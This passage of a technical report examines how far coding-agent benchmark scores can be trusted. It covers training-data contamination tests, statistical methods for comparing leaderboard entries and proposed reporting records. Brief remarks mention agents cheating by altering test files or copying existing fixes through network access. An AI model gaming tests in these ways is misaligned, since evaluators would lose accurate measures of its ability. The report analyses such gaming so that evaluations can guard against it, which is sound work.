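Gemini's drop is not comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

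Some of the loss may come from less informative names rather than from memory. A programmer can tell from the name `QuerySet` that the class deals with database queries, but the replacement, `LedgerSuite`, gives no such clue. Chen and colleagues checked for this with 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them, or about 19 tasks, with or without the disguise. If it had lost the same share of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could mask a difference that small. The disguise increased the number of steps by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, which is more convincing evidence that memory played a part.

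Even so, the experiment mostly measures familiarity with the repository. On one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with disguised names, but submitted the same patch both times. The disguised names evidently kept it from using what it knew about where things were, but it could still work out the fix.

### Comparing old tasks with new ones

If overlap raises scores, models should do better on tasks that are old enough to be in their training data. Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The correlation between the year of the pull request and the share of the top ten systems that solved the task was −0.069, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to 0.012. Newer tasks tended to have slightly lower success rates, but the interval includes zero, so the trend could be due to chance.

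The result provides little evidence for or against overlap, because the comparison includes no tasks too new to have been in the models' training data. All the tasks date from 2023 or earlier, and the top systems are from 2025. If a model trained on the fixes from both 2017 and 2022, its score could be heavily inflated and still show no difference between the two years.

A better test needs tasks that are newer than the model. Badertdinov and colleagues built SWE-rebench to supply them. Their software automatically turns new GitHub issues into tasks like SWE-bench's. The leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. Every model runs five times in the same simple scaffold. In 2025, they compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on fresh tasks from March and April of that year:

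| Open-weight model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

All four models scored lower on the fresh tasks, but some of those tasks were probably harder or unfair. Human reviewers screened SWE-bench Verified, while a language model assessed the fresh tasks' quality. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fresh tasks may be unclear or unsolvable.

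Comparing two models over two periods removes any difference in difficulty that affects both models equally. If model A could have seen the old tasks but model B could not, A's extra advantage on them is:

(A's old score − B's old score) − (A's new score − B's new score)

For example, the January 2025 SWE-rebench tasks appeared after DeepSeek's December version and before its March version. On those tasks, the March version led by 2.6 points (21.7% to 19.1%). On the tasks from March and April, many of which are newer than either version, it trailed by 0.6 points. The difference between these two gaps is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 based on the standard errors that Badertdinov and colleagues report for the four scores, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The method is sound, but a clear result would require more tasks or a larger effect.

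The April 2026 version of the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard used 57 tasks from February. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 64.4%, while the open-weight GLM-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored 62.8%. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so it can't have trained on the tasks. GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, after all the tasks, but did no better. With so few tasks, the 2.5-point gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 is between one and two tasks per run.

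SWE-bench-Live also adds new tasks continuously. According to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), an agent-based program sets up each task's environment automatically, which makes frequent updates practical. Agents scored lower on SWE-bench-Live than on older benchmarks, especially when a fix involved several files or a large codebase. These features make tasks harder, so the lower scores do not measure overlap.

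Fresh tasks can also become contaminated later, because SWE-rebench publishes its old tasks and newer models may train on them. Readers therefore need the dates of both the tasks and the model. A model released in December 2026, for example, could have trained on every task in the April leaderboard.

### Private tasks

Testers can also use tasks whose solutions were never public, such as the SWE-Bench Pro tasks taken from startups' private code. GPT-5 scored much lower on these than on the benchmark's public tasks. Training-data overlap would produce this gap, but so would harder or less familiar private code, and one pair of scores isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

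The tasks that Scale AI holds back could be more useful for detecting whether a model trained on the benchmark's own files. If they are about as hard as the public tasks, a model that trained on the public files should do noticeably better on the public tasks. But if the model had seen the fixes for both sets in the original projects on GitHub, the comparison would not reveal that exposure.

Testing a proprietary model on private tasks makes the tasks less private, because the tester normally has to send the issue and parts of the code to the model owner's servers and trust the owner not to train on them. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines without showing the tasks to anyone.

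### How many points overlap can add

Suppose that a model remembers the fixes for a share *q* of the tasks and solves all of those, and that it solves the rest at a rate *p*. Its score is:

score = q + (1 − q) × p

If a model remembers the answers to 10% of the tasks (*q*) and solves 70% of the rest (*p*), it scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 73%. Memory adds only three percentage points because the model would have solved most of the remembered tasks anyway.

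This assumes that the remembered tasks are as hard for the model as the others. If it could have solved them all without memory, the score stays at 70%. If it would have failed them all, the score rises to 80%. Recall tests can't distinguish these cases because they show only what the model remembers, not what it could have worked out.

Overlap tests also can't show that a model uses what it remembers. Chen and colleagues found signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks for each model, yet GPT-5.1 solved only 44.6%, so it must have failed many tasks that it showed signs of recalling. *E2E-SWE* likewise reports that a large overlap with the original code was far from a guarantee of success. If the model solves remembered tasks at a rate *r* below 100%, the gain is q × (r − p).

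Any estimate depends heavily on how "remembered" is defined. For a model with *p* at 70%, the score is 75.4% if *q* is 18%, Chen and colleagues' lower bound for recall of the patch or tests, and 89.5% if *q* is 65%, their lower bound for any recall.

Unequal overlap can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Remembered (q) | Solved among the rest (p) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 73% |
| B | 0% | 72% | 72% |

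Model B solves 72% of new tasks and model A solves 70%, but A ranks higher on the benchmark. If B remembers none of the tasks, A overtakes it once *q*, the share of tasks A remembers, exceeds (0.72 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 6.7%. If both models remembered 10% of the tasks, B would stay ahead, 74.8% to 73.0%. A close comparison therefore depends on the difference in overlap between the two models, and evidence that both have seen some tasks isn't enough to show which one gained more.

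### Whether lower scores on SWE-Bench Pro reveal contamination

Many models have scored far lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination may explain part of the gap. In its February 2026 probe, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model recited a complete reference patch. But the two benchmarks differ in other ways that also affect scores, so the gap doesn't measure contamination alone, although people often treat it as if it did.

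SWE-Bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified. Its reference patches average 107 lines. Reviewers expected most SWE-bench Verified tasks to take an hour or less, and Brand and Denain report that patches average 5 lines for tasks expected to take under 15 minutes and 14 lines for those expected to take between 15 minutes and an hour. SWE-Bench Pro also includes projects in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, while SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. Many of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks were also broken.

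The gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks can greatly overstate the effect of contamination. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's test and 64.6% on the original SWE-Bench Pro, according to the figure that Anthropic copied into its system card. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues measured 95.5% for the same model, and the repairs could not have changed what it had learned in training. The scaffold and settings may have differed between the tests, but most of the gap of almost 32 points probably came from faulty tasks and grading.

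The near-equal scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro V2 don't show that either is free of overlap. Dan and colleagues point out that the fixes in Pro V2 are public and older than the models, so the models may have memorized some of them.

### Who can check for overlap

The usual assurances about overlap depend on different people:

| Assurance | What it would show | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
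| The tasks are newer than the stated training cut-off | The model did not train on their fixes | The developer |
| The tasks are newer than the model's release | The same, if the model has not changed since | Anyone with a dated copy of the weights; for a proprietary model, its owner |
| The benchmark's files contain a canary string | The developer could have filtered them out | The developer, though anyone can test whether the model recites the string |
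| The tasks and fixes are private | The model is unlikely to have seen them | The benchmark's owner, or an auditor with access |

A training cut-off is the date after which a developer says it added no more data. Outsiders cannot verify this date, and it may not cover later rounds of fine-tuning. It is safer to test only on tasks published after the model's release, though this may exclude a few tasks that the model never saw.

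A canary string is a unique string that maintainers put in a benchmark's files so that developers can find and remove them from training data. A model that reproduces the string has very likely trained on a file that contained it. A model that doesn't reproduce it may still have trained on the benchmark, because it may not have memorized the string or may have trained on a copy of the tasks without it. Filtering for the string also doesn't remove the original issues and fixes on GitHub, which don't contain it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for published benchmarks, but only a developer can confirm that it applied the filter.

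Open-weight models are easier to test for overlap, even when their training data is secret. A tester can save the weights, wait for new issues to appear and be fixed, and then run the saved model on those issues without internet access. Anyone else with the weights can check that their file has the same fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents) and repeat the test.

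## Deciding whether a difference between scores is real

Even when testers match the version, scaffold, settings and hardware as closely as they can, the weaker system may score higher by chance. The lead needed to make chance an unlikely explanation depends mostly on the number of tasks and on how many of them only one system resolves.

### The uncertainty in one score

Two entries lead the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 396 of 500 tasks each, or 79.2%. That was still the top score in the records Bulut read, which run to September 2026. To put an interval around a score like this, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. For a resolve rate *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is:

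SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a 79.2% score on 500 tasks is √(0.792 × 0.208 ÷ 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 75.6% to 82.8%.

The interval shows how much the score might have changed if the benchmark's creators had picked 500 other issues of the same kind. It also includes random variation between attempts, as long as that variation is independent from task to task. It doesn't include errors that shift the results of many tasks in the same direction, such as those caused by slow servers during one run, a tight memory limit or memorized fixes. Adding more tasks doesn't reduce these errors.

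The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. If an agent tends to solve or fail related tasks together, 500 tasks provide less information than the formula implies. Miller found that accounting for this kind of dependence tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions shared a passage.

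The mix of projects can also affect the ranking. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, gave each of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified equal weight. One of the two leaders fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, with an interval from 69.0% to 83.3%, and the third-place entry passed it with 78.0%.

Some published intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), Terminal-Bench's intervals reflect only how much repeated attempts vary on the same tasks. The top entry on the archived leaderboard page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* scored 84.7% ± 2.1 on 89 tasks. If that interval covers only variation between attempts, with five attempts per task, an interval that also covered the choice of tasks would be about ± 6.2 points. The narrow interval is right for a claim about those 89 tasks,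 but a claim about similar work in general needs the wider one.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

If two systems each attempted a different random set of 500 tasks and scored about 79%, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.6 points, and would have to exceed 5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. When both attempt the same tasks, a smaller difference can be significant, because most tasks are easy for both or hard for both, and a task-by-task (paired) comparison removes this shared variation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between language models and found that a paired comparison typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

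McNemar's test is the standard method for results that are either a pass or a fail. Suppose that system A resolves 371 of 500 tasks and system B resolves 370:

| | B resolves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A resolves** | 340 | 31 |
| **A fails** | 30 | 99 |

The 340 tasks that both resolve and the 99 that both fail don't help to show which system is better. The test uses only the 61 discordant tasks, which one system resolves and the other does not. If the systems were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin flip. With *b* tasks favoring A and *c* favoring B, the gap has a standard deviation of about √(b + c), so it is significant if:

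|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

For 61 discordant tasks, the threshold is 1.96 × √61, or about 15.3 tasks (3 points). A's lead of one task is well below that. Because 61 is odd, the gap must be odd too, so the smallest gap above the threshold is 17 tasks, a split of 39 to 22. The formula is unreliable when there are few discordant tasks, and testers should then calculate the exact coin-flip probability instead.

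These numbers are typical of the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues compared neighboring entries among the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified. The median gap was one task, and the median number of tasks that only one of the two entries solved was 61.

As with repeated runs, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84) in place of 1.96, which raises the required true lead from 15 tasks to 22, or 4.4 points. If *d* is the share of discordant tasks and δ the true difference, the number of tasks required is approximately:

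n = 2.80² × d ÷ δ²

With *d* at 12.2%, as in the example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,060 tasks and a 1-point difference about 9,600.

### Why the leaders are so hard to separate

Liu and colleagues ran McNemar's test on neighboring entries in four versions of SWE-bench, using the public records of July 30, 2026. In this table, two entries are separable if the test gives a p-value below 0.05.

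| Version | Tasks with results | Entries tested | Range of scores | Separable neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 points | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 points | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 0 of 11 |
| Full test set | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 14 of 23 |

The smallest p-value for any pair of neighboring entries on Verified was 0.545, so no difference between neighbors was close to statistically significant. Entries up to five places apart were not distinguishable either. The full test set separates entries much better because it has more tasks and its entries differ more in ability. Neighbors there differ by a median of 42 tasks.

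Huang analyzed the same public records with a different method and reached a similar conclusion. He gave each project equal weight and required a gap of at least 2 points with an interval that excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 39 failed this test, five passed, and the result for one depended on how he weighted the projects. None of the five passed after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

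The leading systems are hard to separate because they solve mostly the same tasks. Liu and colleagues define a benchmark's effective size for any group of systems as the number of tasks that at least one system in the group resolves and at least one fails. Only these tasks can affect a comparison within the group.

| Group on SWE-bench Verified | All resolve | None resolves | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
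| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |

Across all 134 entries, the benchmark's effective size is 468 tasks, so it distinguishes weak systems from strong ones well. For the two leaders, the effective size is 36 tasks, and each leader solves 18 that the other doesn't.

Faulty tasks don't seem to be the main reason for this pattern. Before any of these systems existed, human reviewers had rated 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten leaders resolve as taking under 15 minutes, but only 14% of the 51 tasks that none of the ten resolves. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's later test, so it must have resolved at least 36 of those 51, perhaps with help from memorized fixes.

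Two systems with similar scores could still have different strengths. To check for this, Liu and colleagues calculated how far the tasks solved by one system are nested within those solved by another:

nesting = tasks both resolve ÷ tasks the lower-scoring system resolves

A nesting value of 1 means the lower-scoring system solves nothing the other one misses. For the two tied leaders, nesting is 378 ÷ 396, or 0.955. If their successes were unrelated, it would be about 0.79, the same as their resolve rate. Among the 16 entries with at least 370 resolved tasks, the median was 0.935, against an expected 0.774. The ten best entries together resolve only 449 tasks, 53 more than either leader alone.

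Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very slowly. For the closest pairs of leading systems that weren't tied, Liu and colleagues estimate that the benchmark would typically need about 26,000 tasks to make the observed differences significant. If the tasks that only one of the two systems solved split 60 to 40, about 900 would be enough. New tasks help most when a better system solves them and a slightly weaker one does not.

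### Deleting the tasks that everyone solves

Removing the 285 tasks that make no difference to the top ten may not help separate neighboring scores. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by rescoring the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that separate at least some of the top twenty. The range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still none of the 29 pairs of neighbors were separable.

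In the earlier example, A leads B by 31 discordant tasks to 30. Cutting the benchmark from 500 tasks to 209 raises that lead from 0.2 points to 0.5. The significance threshold is still about 15 tasks, but in points it rises from 3.1 to 7.3. McNemar's test doesn't use the deleted tasks, so its result doesn't change.

Deleting tasks can also discard evidence. Three pairs of neighboring systems swapped places in the rescored list. Two systems in the top twenty can't swap, because all twenty had the same result on every deleted task, but some of those tasks did separate systems further down. Removing tasks that every system solves still saves money on future runs, though the wider spread of scores doesn't make the ranking more precise.

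### The luck in the top score

The highest of many noisy scores is probably inflated by luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size in *SOTA or Luck?*, using a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries. They drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the entries on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same system's score on all 500 tasks. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average excess to the size of the full benchmark.

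The correction was 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Xu and colleagues also checked the method on 14 benchmarks by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Each of those seven is weak evidence that the new leader was better than the old one. The rise over the whole year is much stronger evidence of progress because it is the sum of all 13 gains.

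### Tiers, rank intervals and many comparisons

A leaderboard can show groups of systems with similar results instead of exact ranks. Liu and colleagues built such tiers by going down the list from the top. An entry joins the current tier if McNemar's test finds no significant difference between it and the tier's top entry. Otherwise it starts a new tier. The top 30 entries formed three tiers of 8, 12 and 10.

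Entries on either side of a tier boundary may not differ significantly. The lowest entry in the first tier resolved 382 tasks and the highest in the second resolved 378, which is not a significant difference under the test. They are in different tiers only because the entry with 378 differs significantly from the overall leader.

The number of tiers also depends on how the tester handles multiple comparisons. Thirty systems form 435 pairs, so if all thirty were equally good, a 5% error rate could produce about 22 false differences. Holm's correction guards against this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 435, the next with 0.05 ÷ 434, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. The correction reduced the number of separable pairs from 194 to 41 and the number of tiers from three to two, with 19 and 11 entries.

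Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A buyer who chose two products before seeing any scores is making one comparison and needs no correction. Someone who picks the biggest gap on a leaderboard, or claims that one system beats all the others, has made many comparisons and does need it. Differences can remain significant after correction. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of about 160 accounting tasks, 34 of the 36 gaps between models did, and the two exceptions were between models next to each other in the ranking.

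A rank interval gives the range of places a system could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate it from pairwise tests with Holm's correction:

best plausible rank = 1 + systems significantly better

worst plausible rank = all systems − systems significantly worse

If 2 of 30 systems are significantly better than a given entry and 9 are significantly worse, its rank lies between 3 and 21. Resampling the tasks many times and ranking the systems each time is simpler, but it gives intervals that are too narrow when systems are tied. In simulations with ties, Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for simple resampling.

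To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues sampled fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Their 80% intervals for the two leaders of SWE-bench Verified ranged from first to sixth place, and 13 entries shared the top tier. With 99% intervals, the top tier had 29 entries. A report that publishes tiers therefore needs to state the rule that defines them and the confidence level used.

### When the test finds no difference

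If a test can't separate two systems, they may be equal, or the benchmark may be too small to show the difference. An interval for the gap helps to distinguish these cases:

gap ± 1.96 × √(b + c) ÷ n

In the example with 61 discordant tasks, the gap is 0.2 ± 3.1 points, so A could be anywhere from 2.9 points worse than B to 3.3 points better.

To claim that two systems are practically equal, a tester should state in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. The example would support calling the systems practically equal with a limit of 4 points, but with a limit of 2 points it establishes neither a winner nor equality.

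A test may also fail to separate system A from B, and B from C, but still show that A is better than C. A tier of "inseparable" systems may therefore contain pairs that a direct comparison would separate.

### Which method to use with the available results

If both testers publish task-level results, the reader should first check that the two files cover the same tasks and treat missing results the same way. The reader can then count the four outcomes, run McNemar's test, and report the gap with its interval. The discordant tasks are also worth examining. There are usually only a few dozen, and they may show that one system's losses come from timeouts or from a single project.

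When only totals are available, the number of discordant tasks (those that only one system solved) is unknown, but some gaps are too small to be significant whatever that number is. With one attempt per task, the lowest p-value the exact test can give for a gap of five tasks is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, so two systems must differ by at least six tasks to reach significance at the 0.05 level. In Vals AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 5 scored 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, a gap of four tasks. If each score comes from a single run, that gap cannot be significant.

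For larger gaps, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one score. This is based on many pairs of systems, including those on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Assuming that the two results are independent is safer and gives a higher threshold. The table shows both thresholds for systems that score about 80% with one attempt per task.

| Tasks | Wang's rule of thumb | Independent results |
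|---|---|---|
| 66 (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 9.7 points | 13.6 points |
| 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1) | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 731 (SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks) | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 2,294 (full SWE-bench) | 1.6 | 2.3 |

A gap above the higher threshold is probably not due to chance, and one below the lower threshold is inconclusive. If the gap falls between the two thresholds, the task-level results could show whether it is due to chance.

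*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that one version of a model resolved 439 of 731 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro and another resolved 474. Treating the results as independent gave an interval from −0.2 to 9.7 points for the difference and a p-value of 0.059, just short of significance. By McNemar's formula, the 35-task gap would be significant if fewer than about 319 tasks were resolved by only one of the versions. That number would be about 344 if the versions' successes were unrelated. Two versions of one model almost certainly overlap more than that, so the improvement is probably real.

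If each system ran several times, the tester should average the results for each task before comparing systems. A system that resolves a task in all three attempts scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds twice scores 0.67. The tester then calculates the standard error from the differences between these averages, one per task. *MindForge* (2026) follows this procedure with three runs per model. Counting 500 tasks with three attempts each as 1,500 independent results would make the confidence interval too narrow, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

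Repeating a benchmark run reduces only the error that comes from chance variation between runs. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single run has a total standard error of 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs would lower it to about 1.6, but more runs could not lower it below 1.5, because that much error comes from the choice of tasks.

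Much of that remaining error cancels in a paired comparison of similar systems, so repeated runs can help more there. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. The gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with one result per task and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model.

When a leaderboard gives only an average and an interval for each system, a difference can be real even if the intervals overlap, so the common check for overlap is too strict. On the archived Terminal-Bench page, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% ± 2.2 and SageAgent with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.4% ± 2.2. The intervals overlap, but the gap is 3.8 points and its margin of error is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points, so Codex's lead on those 89 tasks is unlikely to be luck. The first two entries, at 84.7% ± 2.1 and 84.5% ± 2.6, are far too close to rank,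 although the page describes the order of its top ten as real. These intervals probably cover only variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, so neither comparison shows how the systems would perform on other tasks.

### Whether 3 points is a good threshold

Anthropic advises doubting leads below 3 points until testers document and match their setups. It assumes that ordinary confidence intervals already span 1 to 2 points and that differences in hardware add further uncertainty.

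The advice works reasonably well for SWE-bench Verified, where a lead of about 3 points is the threshold for significance in McNemar's test for two typical neighbors on the leaderboard. But that threshold applies even when the setups match perfectly, so documentation alone doesn't make a 2-point lead convincing. Anthropic's estimate of 1 to 2 points also seems too low. On 500 tasks, one standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points in each direction.

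A 3-point threshold is far too lenient for benchmarks with few tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Anthropic used for its main experiment, 3 points is fewer than three tasks. On the full SWE-bench, which is much larger, a 2-point lead between well-matched systems could easily be real.

A better approach is to subtract separate allowances for chance and for differences in setup. Suppose one system leads another by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, 61 tasks were solved by only one of them, and their memory limits may have differed. Chance accounts for up to 3.1 points. Anthropic found that five times the usual memory added 1.5 points on SWE-bench tasks. Subtracting both allowances leaves 0.4 points of the lead, whereas a 4-point lead would be smaller than the two allowances combined.

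Scores from runs under different conditions can be compared only when someone has measured the effect of the unmatched condition and found it small. Internet access and the scaffold can affect scores far more than memory does. If either is unknown, even a 10-point lead may be weak evidence of a difference between the models, and the only good remedy is to run both systems again under the same conditions.

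## Reporting a score that others can compare

Many of the missing details that weaken a comparison between two coding agents are ones the testers knew but did not report. Researchers and government bodies have proposed what testers should report, but none of the main proposals covers every factor that can affect a coding agent's score. The proposal that asks for the most detail about a run does not cover agents.

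### What the existing proposals ask for

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. Under its 13 reporting items, benchmark makers should release the tasks and the evaluation harness, guard against training-data overlap, estimate the effect of known flaws, and report statistical significance and baselines. An agent that does nothing is a good baseline. On tau-bench's airline tasks, where some requests are impossible and the right response is to change nothing, such an agent scored 38% and beat one built on GPT-4o.

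In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a common evaluation harness that logs every request to the model and tracks tokens and cost. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, and published all the logs. Before that, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of those models in the same scaffold.

Liu and colleagues want each leaderboard entry to include a machine-readable record of the model, scaffold, version and number of attempts, and of whether anyone modified the evaluation harness.

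The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

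| Proposal | Written for | Main requirements | Main gap for comparing coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Benchmark makers | Open tasks and grading, known flaws, significance, baselines | Says little about the settings of a particular run |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | People who run agents | One harness, full logs, tokens and cost | No longer adds new models |
| Model-scaffold-version record | Leaderboard maintainers | Names, versions, attempts, changes to the harness | Leaves out effort, hardware and network access |
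| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Anyone who tests or deploys AI | Protocol settings, task-level results, qualified claims | Voluntary, and leaves the number of attempts open |
| International Network's guide | Outside testers | Model version, host, code version, all settings, full logs | Excludes agents |

Few testers follow these proposals in full. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks. None met every reporting item, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. Some newer benchmarks do better. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, goes through the checklist and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has grown to 26,597 attempts, but its maintainers have paused adding new models. SWE-bench had not adopted a standard record by November 2026, when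 Bulut still had to clean up the model and scaffold names himself.

### Where the proposals disagree

The proposals differ on whether repeated runs are optional. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the NIST draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and its researchers use five per task in their own work. Two agents can have the same average score while one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time, and a single run can't show this difference. Leaderboards have another reason to set a fixed minimum, because testers who choose the number of runs may stop after a lucky one. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a coding leaderboard that now runs every model three times and reports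 both pass@3 and pass^3.

Using the same settings for every model can also conflict with using the best settings for each. The International Network's guide handles this well by separating grading from the agent's work. Grading should always be the same, but prompts and model settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. CAISI adds that each benchmark should have standard rules about what agents may use. A developer could then choose its own prompt and effort level, but could not give its agent internet access that others lack.

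Liu and colleagues advise organizations with their own benchmarks to reject patches that touch test files. This would stop some cheating, but it would also reject every correct patch for the Flipt task in SWE-Bench Pro, because a correct patch has to update a file stored with the test data. Dan and colleagues instead restore test files before grading, which removes most of the risk of cheating without failing the agent for changing them.

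Government guidance is still of little help to someone comparing coding agents. The International Network refers readers to the NIST draft and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for help with testing agents. A second NIST guide, on the statistics of benchmark scores, illustrates its methods with three question-answering benchmarks, according to CAISI. A third NIST guide, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organizations design tests around their own needs. This is useful to a buyer, but two organizations that follow it will usually get scores that can't be compared.

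### A minimum record

The following record combines these proposals with the factors known to change coding-agent scores. A tester who doesn't know a value should write "unknown", because an empty cell could also mean the condition did not apply.

| Field | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester and dates | Who ran the test, and when | Online services and outside software change over time |
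| Benchmark | Version, subset and the ID of every task run | Repairs and exclusions change the test |
| Model | Exact snapshot, host, numerical precision, safeguards on or off | One name can cover several systems |
| Reasoning effort | Level or token budget, and whether the tester chose it before seeing results | Effort can add 20 points, and picking the best level afterwards inflates the score |
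| Scaffold | Name, version, prompts, tools and any changes | The same model can score very differently in another scaffold |
| Sampling | Values of temperature, top-p and top-k | "Default" means different values in different programs |
| Attempts and selection | Attempts per task, the metric, and how the system picks a patch | Pass@5 can be far higher than pass@1 |
| Budgets | Limits on time, turns, tokens and spending, and how many attempts reached each | A limit can cut off an attempt that would have succeeded |
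| Hardware | Guaranteed and maximum memory, processors, number of tasks run at once | Containers can crash or slow down |
| Network | What the agent could reach, including search tools outside the container and later project history | The agent may copy the existing fix |
| Missing results | Number, causes and how they count | They change the denominator |
| Task-level outcomes | Result, patch and test report for every attempt | Others can regrade the work and run paired tests |
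| Cost | Input, cached and output tokens, with prices and their date | Prices change, and caching lowers the bill |
| Overlap checks | Dates of the tasks and the model, and the results of any tests | The model may have memorized fixes |

A score should be reported with the ID and outcome of each task, not just the number of tasks. Epoch AI says on its SWE-bench Verified page that it runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. If no two of them left out the same task, the three tests share only 450 tasks. With the task IDs and outcomes, a reader could recompute all three scores on the shared tasks.

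The benchmark's name doesn't specify the budget either. The original SWE-Bench Pro paper reported a limit of 50 turns, but the leaderboard page from Deng and colleagues gives a limit of 250 turns and no cap on cost. Some later testers counted any attempt that cost more than five dollars as a failure, and version 2 uses a 50-minute time limit. For GPT-5 at high effort, the paper reports a score of 41.8% and the page reports 36.3%. A higher turn limit should not lower a score, so some other condition probably changed.

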